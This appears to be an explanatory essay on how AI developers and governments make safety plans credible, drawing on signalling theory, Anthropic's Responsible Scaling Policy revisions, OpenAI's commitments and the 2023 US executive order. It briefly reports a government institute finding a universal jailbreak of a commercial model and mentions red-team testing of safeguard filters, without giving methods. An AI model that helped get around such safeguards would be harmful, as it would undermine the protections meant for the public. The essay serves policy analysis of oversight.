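# How AI developers and governments can make their plans credible to rivals and regulators

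## What makes a statement of intention credible

AI companies and governments regularly announce which advanced AI systems they plan to build, which dangers they will test for, what they will withhold from the public and when they would stop. A competing company uses these announcements to decide how much time it can spend on safety testing without falling behind, a regulator to decide which developers to watch more closely, and a foreign government to decide how worried to be. None of them can directly check whether an announcement is true, because most of what it describes has not happened yet.

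A disclosure of plans is credible when a sceptical listener has good reason to believe it, either because lying would seriously harm the speaker or because others would discover the lie. Most of the ideas for analysing this come from economics and the study of international relations, where scholars have asked since the 1950s how a state can get others to believe its threats and promises. In the 2020s researchers began to apply these ideas to AI.

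A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, knows its own plans, budgets and internal test results, and outsiders mostly do not. Suppose, for simplicity, that careful developers would delay a dangerous model and reckless ones would release it anyway. Both gain from sounding careful, since regulators then leave them alone and customers and recruits trust them. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek writes more generally that a person cannot credibly convey private information when others know she has an incentive to bluff.

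In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that outsiders had only OpenAI's word for this. OpenAI may well have been telling the truth, but a company with a weaker fix would have had every reason to issue the same statement.

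### Intention, plan, capability and conduct

Statements about the future of AI often conflate intentions, plans, capabilities and conduct, which need different kinds of evidence. An intention is what an actor wants to do, and a plan is the steps it has decided to take. Capability is what it is able to do, and conduct is what it has done.

A company might promise to pause training if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its intention is to avoid contributing to such a weapon. Its plan might name the tests, how often staff will run them, and who has the authority to stop training. Its capability includes whether those tests would detect the danger and whether its security would prevent theft of a paused model. Its conduct is what it did the last time a test had a bad result. A regulator could be confident that the company's intention is good and still find that the plan gives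 no one the authority to stop training, or that the company has ignored a detailed plan in the past.

States also need to judge a rival's intentions separately from its capabilities. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which counting missiles could not answer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. A foreign government may be unsure whether AI could ever confer an overwhelming military advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Only the last doubt concerns intention, but the more an adversary doubts that such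 an advantage is possible or that the United States will get it, the less reassurance about intention it needs before it rules out a preventive attack.

Rivals, regulators and the public want to know different things. Rival companies and governments mostly want to know how soon the other side will reach some capability, and whether it will hold back if they do. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, warns that without reliable ways to show that AI work is not threatening, developers will cut more corners on safety for fear that others will outcompete them. Regulators want to know whether a plan satisfies the law and whether it was followed. Where the law lets them demand documents in confidence, they can work with details that no company would publish. Members of the public want to know whether the systems around them are safe, but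 they rarely have the documents or expertise to judge, so they depend on someone else's check.

If a developer says that its next model may be dangerous, a regulator may hear a warning, an investor a boast, and a competitor a reason to hurry. Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who applies signalling games to AI companies, stresses that workers, competitors, consumers and regulators may each take something different from the same signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) adds that a company cannot choose which of its acts carry information, since others can draw conclusions from anything it visibly does or fails to do.

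### What a pledge is worth

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for a statement that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false. Patell and Guest give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example. Cheap talk is useful when neither side gains by lying, as when two drivers approaching a narrow bridge say who will go first. It is less credible when the speaker would want the listener to believe the statement even if it were false, as with a safety pledge. Rosenstock goes further, arguing that declarations of ethical commitment cannot, on their own, be signals of ethical intent. They become signals only if the actors who make them reliably behave differently from the actors who don't.

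A costly signal is an act or promise that an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that potential loss adds to the signal's credibility.

Suppose a regulator thinks that 40% of developers are careful and 60% are reckless. All the careful developers make a public safety pledge, and so do 80% of the reckless ones. Out of 100 developers, 40 careful ones and 48 reckless ones have then pledged. For any developer that pledges, the chance that it is careful is

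P(careful | pledge) = (0.40 × 1.00) / (0.40 × 1.00 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.40 / 0.88 ≈ 45%

The regulator began at 40% and has hardly moved. Now suppose that outsiders are likely to catch a developer that breaks the pledge, and that getting caught is expensive, so that only 10% of reckless developers still dare to make it. The pledges now come from 40 careful developers and 6 reckless ones:

P(careful | pledge) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.40 / 0.46 ≈ 87%

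The two cases differ only in the temptation facing the reckless developers. The wording of the pledge and the behaviour of the careful developers are the same in both.

As a rough rule, a false pledge stops being worthwhile for a reckless developer when *p* × *c* is greater than *b*, where *b* is what the developer gains from pledging, *c* is what it loses if someone exposes the breach, and *p* is the chance of exposure. If the pledge brings $20 million worth of goodwill and exposure would cost $100 million, outsiders need a better than one in five chance of catching the breach. Deterring false pledges therefore requires both that outsiders can see inside the company and that they care enough about a breach to penalize it.

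The cost can also be too high. Suppose the pledge becomes so burdensome that only half the careful developers can make it, while 10% of the reckless ones still do. Then 20 careful and 6 reckless developers pledge, and the regulator's confidence that a pledging developer is careful falls to about 77%. The other 20 careful developers make up 27% of those that don't pledge, and the regulator can't easily tell them from the reckless ones. Rosenstock describes this danger, noting that a company may be unable to send an expensive signal and stay competitive.

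### Four ways to pay

The modern distinction between kinds of costly signal goes back to the political scientist James Fearon. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders in a crisis can convince each other that they are serious. A leader can tie hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish the leader for breaking, or sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. Tying hands harms the leader only if the leader later backs down, whereas sunk costs are lost whatever happens next.

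Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, reads Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs as one between commitment and signalling. An actor that ties its hands changes what it will later find sensible to do. Sinking costs only reveals something about the actor that was willing to incur them, without changing the later choice.

Fearon modeled each method as a game. In equilibrium, leaders in both games never bluff, meaning they never send the costly signal and then give way when challenged. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war at the outset. He acknowledged a remaining puzzle, since the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

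Quek noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These two differences allow four combinations, so Quek added the missing two, instalment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI.

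| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the price? | An example in AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a breach triggers it | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often bit by bit | No | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
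| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, keeping the promise earns some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

CSET's "Decoding Intentions" defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. Read strictly, this definition fits tied hands better than the other kinds of costly signal, since a sunk cost can be paid by honest and dishonest senders alike. The difference affects how much weight an outsider should give each kind.

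A public commitment to test models constrains a developer only to the extent that someone would notice a breach and that staff, customers, courts or voters would care. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Shareholders might be just as forgiving of a company that profited from breaking a safety promise.

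Spending on a testing facility is easier to see, but it helps distinguish careful developers from reckless ones only if the careful ones are more willing to spend. Patell and Guest argue that the opposite holds for states close to gaining overwhelming power through AI. An aggressive state gains more from being left in peace than a restrained one does, because it can use the time to prepare to dominate others, so it will willingly spend as much. The argument concerns an extreme situation between states, but a weaker version applies to companies. A developer that plans to race ahead may have the most to gain from a few years without regulation, and funding a laboratory full of safety testers could be a cheap way to get that time.

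Instalment costs continue into the future. Accounting for chip use is an example because the developer must keep paying for equipment and staff and putting up with the inconvenience. In another example from CSET's brief, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the revenue it gave up as an instalment cost that made its commitment to safety more believable. Their reading is plausible, though an outsider in 2023 could not easily have told a cautious delay from an unfinished product. The brief contrasted Anthropic's restraint with OpenAI's conduct, and Toner was on OpenAI's board when it appeared. Fujita (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a Japanese translation of the brief's summary, relays a press report that the brief became a major cause of the rift between the board and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

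Quek points out that a sender paying in instalments may stop. A developer's promise of five years of monitoring therefore needs backing too, perhaps from a binding contract or a law.

Reducible costs, the least familiar kind, are paid up front and recovered in part or in full if the signaler follows through. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. If it goes to war, the shelters reduce its losses and so offset part of what it spent, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Investment in interpretable models can work in a similar way if it is useful to a developer that inspects its models before release but not to one that skips the inspection. Patell and Guest suggest a purer version, in which a state places assets in escrow, gets them back if it keeps its word and forfeits them if it does not. They consider this among the more promising kinds of signal, but the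 deposit would have to be worth more than whatever the state could gain by cheating.

Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of signal. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that Country X threatens Country Z with war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of signal at a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, only the high cost made the threat more credible than no cost did. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. These results are weak evidence about how AI regulators would respond, because the scenario was deliberately bare, it concerned threats and not promises of restraint, and the reducible cost was fully refundable. They do suggest that small gestures of good faith may not make a developer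 more credible.

Real actors are also reluctant to bind themselves. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) argues that the theory of tied hands, which Thomas Schelling developed in the 1950s and 1960s, gives a false picture of how states behave. Reiter contends that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they make flexible commitments that leave them a way out. If he is right about states facing nuclear war, companies in a fast-moving market probably behave the same way. A corporate safety pledge is therefore likely to contain exceptions, and it makes sense to look for them first.

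### Claims that outsiders can check

A penalty for breaking a commitment works only if someone can detect the violation. That requires verification, which means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on the word of the party that made it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by a large group of researchers at companies, universities and policy institutes, was the most influential early treatment of this question for AI. It observed that many AI companies had adopted ethical principles, but that outsiders were poorly placed to judge whether the companies lived up to them. It drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround flying, rather than because the manufacturer's publicity stresses safety.

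The 2020 report "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can produce evidence and arguments about how likely they are to be true. This standard is looser than mathematical proof, but it still excludes much of what companies say. "We take safety seriously" does not meet it, because no observation would count against the statement. An outsider could check the claim "We will test every model for help with biological weapons before our own staff use it, and publish the results within 30 days" by asking for the test records and looking at the publication date.

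The main way to make an intention checkable is to turn it into a plan and follow it. Nobody can inspect what a board of directors wants, so outsiders have to check whether the board has written down a plan, given someone the authority to carry it out, and followed it so far.

Brundage and colleagues divided the means of checking into three groups:

- Institutional mechanisms work on people's incentives and make their behaviour easier to see. The group includes audits by third parties, exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, payments to people who report flaws, and the sharing of information about accidents.
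- Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular AI system. Audit trails record how a developer built and used it, interpretability research helps people understand its workings, and privacy-preserving methods limit the exposure of personal data.
- Hardware mechanisms concern the physical machines. Secure chips can support claims about privacy and security, precise measurement of computing power can support claims about how a company uses its resources, and public funding for computing lets academics test what companies say.

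The groups depend on each other. A record of computing use is of little help unless an auditor is allowed to read it, and without a reliable record, the auditor has only the company's account to work from.

Brundage and colleagues imagine an AI developer asking whether it can verify that its competitors will follow good practice and not cut corners to gain an advantage. This is hard to verify because it involves confirming that something does not exist. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem between states. An adversary would need to confirm that the powerful AI systems it knows about cannot or will not be used against it, and that there are no others. To rule out hidden systems, it might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the other country. A company's regulator faces a smaller version of this problem, because a thorough examination of one model does not reveal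 anything about another that the company is using internally and has not disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues accepted that some important claims cannot be verified. They also thought that being able to check claims would not be enough unless governments and standards bodies also aligned developers' incentives with the public interest. In his later essay on benign development, Brundage writes that verifiability may sometimes be too high a standard.

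### Why a sincere plan may still change

Even if a regulator correctly concludes that a developer means what it says, the regulator knows only what the developer intends today.

Plans change for legitimate reasons. New evidence may show that a test was useless, or that a danger was smaller or larger than people thought. A competitor may release a model that makes a promised delay pointless. Plans also change when the people behind them change, as when founders leave, investors gain board seats, or elections replace governments. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Standard models of signalling assume that an actor's underlying character, its "type", stays fixed throughout the game, but in practice it changes. A signal that would convince observers if the actor's aims were fixed may fail when they know those aims could change.

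In the earlier example, the regulator was 87% confident that a developer making the expensive pledge was careful. If one in five careful developers becomes reckless over the next two years, and no reckless one reforms, that confidence should drop to about 70% by then, even though nobody lied.

Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty, the power shift problem. Success can weaken the penalties for breaking a promise, and those penalties could matter least when outsiders most need the promise to hold. A financial penalty that would hurt a company today may look trivial once its AI systems have multiplied its revenue, and a state with overwhelming power may stop caring what other states think of it.

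One response is to take an action that makes the forbidden step difficult or impossible later, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. An example would be building AI systems that reliably refuse to help attack other countries' sovereignty. They do not think anyone knows how to do this yet. Developers cannot make today's models refuse reliably, and a guarantee would also have to cover later models that the present ones help to build. Locking in a rule permanently is also risky, because the rule may be bad.

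A more modest response is to assume that credibility declines over time. Patell and Guest see value in continuing diplomacy because repeated contact gives fresh evidence about whether aims have changed. The equivalent for a company is regular disclosure, with the conditions for changing the plan stated in advance. If a developer says beforehand that it will reconsider a pause when a competitor releases a comparable model, and then does so openly, outsiders can check the change against the stated condition. They have much less evidence to judge by if the developer drops the pause quietly and explains later.

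### What proof gives away

More disclosure seems likely to make most statements of intention more credible, but information that proves compliance may also help a rival to catch up, copy or attack (the transparency-security trade-off).

Evidence that makes a claim credible can also reveal information that a developer or government needs to protect. The most convincing evidence that a training run, the process that produces a model, stayed below an agreed size would be the full records of the run, but these would also show a competitor how to build the model. A company could publish every attack it tried to prove that its safeguards work, but criminals could then work out which attacks it had not tried. A government could reassure foreign inspectors by opening its data centres to them, but they would also learn where the data centres are and how well the sites are protected. Patell and Guest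 note that verification becomes particularly hard when developers want to keep their methods from spreading to adversaries.

A careful developer and a reckless one can both refuse to publish their training methods and give the same true reason, so secrecy alone does not show whether a developer is acting in bad faith.

A company can partly resolve the conflict between credibility and secrecy by choosing who sees its evidence. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that how a capability is revealed, and through which channel, matters as well as whether it is revealed. A company can show its full records to a regulator or an outside assessor under a duty of confidence and publish only the conclusion, so that fewer people learn its secrets. The public then relies on the assessor's word instead of the company's, which is an improvement only if the assessor knew enough to judge the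 records, saw the ones that mattered and was free to report bad news.

Anyone weighing a developer's or a government's account of its plans can first ask what it has disclosed, and whether that is evidence of intention, plan, capability or conduct. They can then ask who received the disclosure, since a confidential file and a press release reach different people, and disclosers are candid in different ways in each. They can also ask who is able to check the disclosure and with what access, what the discloser withheld, and whether an honest actor would have had the same reason to withhold it. Finally, they can ask who would find out if the promise were broken, and what the party that made it would lose.

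## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a published promise and its revision

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The RSP is a safety framework, a document that states which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily, before laws such as California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. By July 2026 the company had revised it eight times. In the largest revision, in February 2026, it gave up its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

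In July 2023, two months before the RSP appeared, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four other companies made a looser set of eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a stolen model. Nine more companies joined later. The government attached no deadlines or penalties and did not ask for proof of compliance.

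Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean poor security or good security that the company had not disclosed, so two years after the promise outsiders still could not tell which companies had kept it.

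### The if-then promise

The RSP was more specific. Its basic form is an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place or pause. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on the policy's third version, helped to popularise the term "if-then commitment".

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, for example, calls for ASL-3, which includes filtering out dangerous answers and securing the model's weights more tightly. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's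 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

This is much closer to a checkable claim than "we take safety seriously", but Anthropic kept the important judgements for itself. It chose the tests and decided whether a result crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough.

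The promise affected Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological weapons threshold. A careful developer would do the same. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. That may be right, but an outsider would find the explanation more persuasive if Anthropic had given it six months earlier.

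In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required, a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies publish such a list about themselves. Anthropic also rewrote some of the rules it had missed, extending the testing interval from three months to six and replacing the fixed buffer with informal estimates. Outsiders learned that Anthropic was candid about small breaches but inclined to respond to them by loosening the rules.

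### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, uses a table to separate what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that could dramatically accelerate research, it recommends that developers show that not even hackers backed by the most capable states could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Its own plan for that stage is to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and submit its reports to outside review.

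The remaining pause commitment is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them.

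Anthropic has no duty to delay in the situation most people worry about, in which a rival is close behind and careless. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would not stop if a competitor had already released a comparable model, but under the policy it is enough that a rival may soon develop one.

The second undertaking is also hard to trigger, because it doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic has five close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its risks are contained. The chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even if all five could, Anthropic would need strong evidence of it, which it would rarely have because companies know so little about each other's safeguards.

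Anthropic weakened its promise but agreed to disclose more. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security and safety work. It describes the goals as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. It reserves the right to change them but says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier just because it has failed to meet them.

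One of Anthropic's goals was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. This improves on a general pledge because Anthropic could have missed the goal and the deadline was public, but Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result itself.

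Risk Reports, the other addition, appear every three to six months. They cover the models Anthropic has released and any internal ones it thinks pose significant extra risk, and they explain why the company considers the risk worth taking. Anthropic can redact them to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to comply with the law. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers highly capable models and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer sees a nearly complete text and can publish criticisms, including of the redactions. Version 3.0 also gave ordinary staff the unredacted reports, which put many more people in a position to object. In July 2026 Anthropic cut this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because some material had become too sensitive to circulate widely.

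### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument is that one developer cannot make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

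Another argument for the revision is that the old policy discouraged honest assessments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a perverse incentive to find that the threshold was still some way off. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The same facts support a less flattering reading, that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to become expensive.

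Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, took significant responsibility for the change. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post argued that if the commitment had always depended on what others did, the policy could have said so directly, and that moving from an unconditional promise to a conditional one is a massive change.

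The commenter has the stronger argument. Corporate documents often warn that the rules may change, and few readers would take such a warning to cancel the central promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable. In his follow-up, *Dive Into The Details*, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He adds that if the recommended measures are needed to keep everyone safe, then by Anthropic's own account anything less is insufficient.

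The RSP ties Anthropic's hands, in Fearon's sense, only to the extent that revising it hurts the company. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors, and no one outside the company can veto it. The only penalty is therefore damage to its reputation. Critics complained loudly, but when Anthropic listed its shares nine months later, investors valued it at $2 trillion on the first day of trading. We cannot know what the valuation would have been without the revision, but the penalty doesn't seem to have been large.

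### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made its plans depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In its 2018 Charter, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

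The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to the RSP, contained a very different clause. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

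| Promise | Trigger | What the company undertakes | Can outsiders see the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | A safety-conscious project nears AGI | Stop competing and help | Partly, but OpenAI judges the project's values and chances |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements only after a public announcement | Mostly, since releases are public |
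| Anthropic's RSP, when it leads | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until risk is contained or the lead is gone | Hardly, as it depends on rivals' unreleased work |
| Anthropic's RSP, when rivals are careful | Every close competitor can show that risk is contained | Match them, delaying if necessary | Partly, if rivals publish good evidence |

Making Anthropic's promise conditional on rivals' behavior can discourage them from cutting corners, much as a threat to match price cuts can discourage a price war. Suppose that skipping some safeguards saves a developer three months. If Anthropic has promised to wait regardless of what others do, a rival that skips them gains a three-month lead. If the rival knows that Anthropic will respond by speeding up too, it gains little and faces a more dangerous world.

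This works only if each company can see what the other is doing. A careful developer that cannot prove it is careful should expect Anthropic to treat it as a possible threat, and so has less reason to wait. OpenAI's 2025 clause is better in this respect because it depends on a public event, and the promised announcement would give everyone notice. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest, since OpenAI needs only to stay somewhat safer than that developer.

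Rivals learn much less from Anthropic's clause. They know that Anthropic will not wait for them if they are close, but they cannot see when it believes they are. I doubt any developer would drop its safeguards because of this, since those most inclined to do so were probably not waiting for Anthropic. The greater danger is that several companies with such clauses will each cite the others as the reason for going ahead.

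Of the four promises, only the Charter's commits a company to give up the race because a rival is winning. OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and it has kept competing with Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and made safety their selling point. The trigger is so vague that it is hard to call this a breach, but I also don't see how another developer could base its plans on the promise.

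### Two delayed releases

Conduct is better evidence than promises, and Anthropic has delayed models at least twice. CSET interpreted the first delay, of an early Claude, as a costly signal, but that interpretation depends largely on Anthropic's own account. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and put safety research ahead of public release. It began offering Claude more widely in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By then, the gap between Claude and the models the public could already use had narrowed.

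Nobody outside Anthropic could tell how much revenue it gave up by delaying the release. Anthropic also waited only while it believed that a release would push the field forward, and stopped waiting once a competitor had done so. Version 3.0 follows the same pattern, so anyone who took the early delay as proof that Anthropic would pause whatever its rivals did was reading too much into it.

The second delay came on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said the extra six weeks would go towards staffing and technical changes. He said no particular safety or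 security risk had prompted the delay.

That description fits a sentence Anthropic added to the RSP in April better than it fits the undertakings on competitors. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. The delay suggests that the company is willing to hold back without being bound to, which counts in its favour.

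It is less clear that the delay was a costly signal. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, and the company did postpone some revenue. But if investors reward a safety pause, a reckless developer could also benefit from announcing one. The public can see whether new models appear, but checking the part of the announcement about when training runs start requires an assessor with access to the company's records.

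### What an open revision is worth

Anthropic explained its reasons when it published version 3.0, kept the old versions online and, for the smaller updates, posted marked-up copies showing the changes. Mowshowitz was critical, but thought that officially breaking a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later. Rivals and regulators learned in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause unconditionally, and could plan accordingly. If Anthropic had broken the promise silently, they would have kept relying on it.

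Anthropic announced the revision openly, which makes it more likely to report its next change honestly but gives much less reason to believe that the current text will last. If the policy's central promise lasted only until it was about to require a serious sacrifice, a sensible reader will assume that the new promises may be dropped too, particularly those that have not yet required any sacrifice.

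The later amendments have mixed effects on accountability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers, and in July it required itself to disclose, in general terms, when it had redacted a public report. Both changes make it easier to hold the company to account. But Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for automated AI research twice. In April it specified that the threshold referred to the overall pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on these and other changes since the previous report.

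In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November in which the company based this judgement on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, and not on anything it had observed in current ones. The prospectus came five days after the nonprofit METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

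Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold once crossing it no longer meant a possible pause, and it relied on a forecast when it could have waited for proof. This is roughly what one would expect from GovAI's point about incentives. There are other explanations, including the legal risk of leaving investors uninformed and the possibility that progress had sped up. But if the incentive did matter, then the harsher the consequence attached to a threshold, the less regulators can trust a company to say when it has reached it, and they would need someone else to decide.

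A smaller weakness, which would be easier to fix, is that Anthropic doesn't have to give advance notice of changes. It promises to publish each new version of the RSP "prior to or on its effective date", so it can drop a promise on the same day that outsiders learn of the change. Requiring three months' notice, except for changes that tighten the rules, would stop the company from loosening a safeguard days before releasing the model it applies to.

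## Confidential reports to governments: the US order of 2023 and the EU code of practice

Anthropic published its policy but kept most of the evidence behind its judgements private. A government can demand such evidence and promise to keep it confidential. The United States did so by presidential order in October 2023. The European Union did so in its AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The US order required companies to disclose more about what they planned to build, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

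### Reporting a training run before it starts

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Each company had to report on:

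- its ongoing or planned training, and how it protected the process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were guarding them
- the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to get a model to do harm, and what the company had done about the dangers they found.

Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster, whether or not they developed AI, also had to report its location and total computing power.

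The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of its maximum speed, it would need about 29 days. Officials could therefore have checked the training reports against the cluster reports. If a company had declared several such clusters but no large training runs, officials would have had reason to ask it why.

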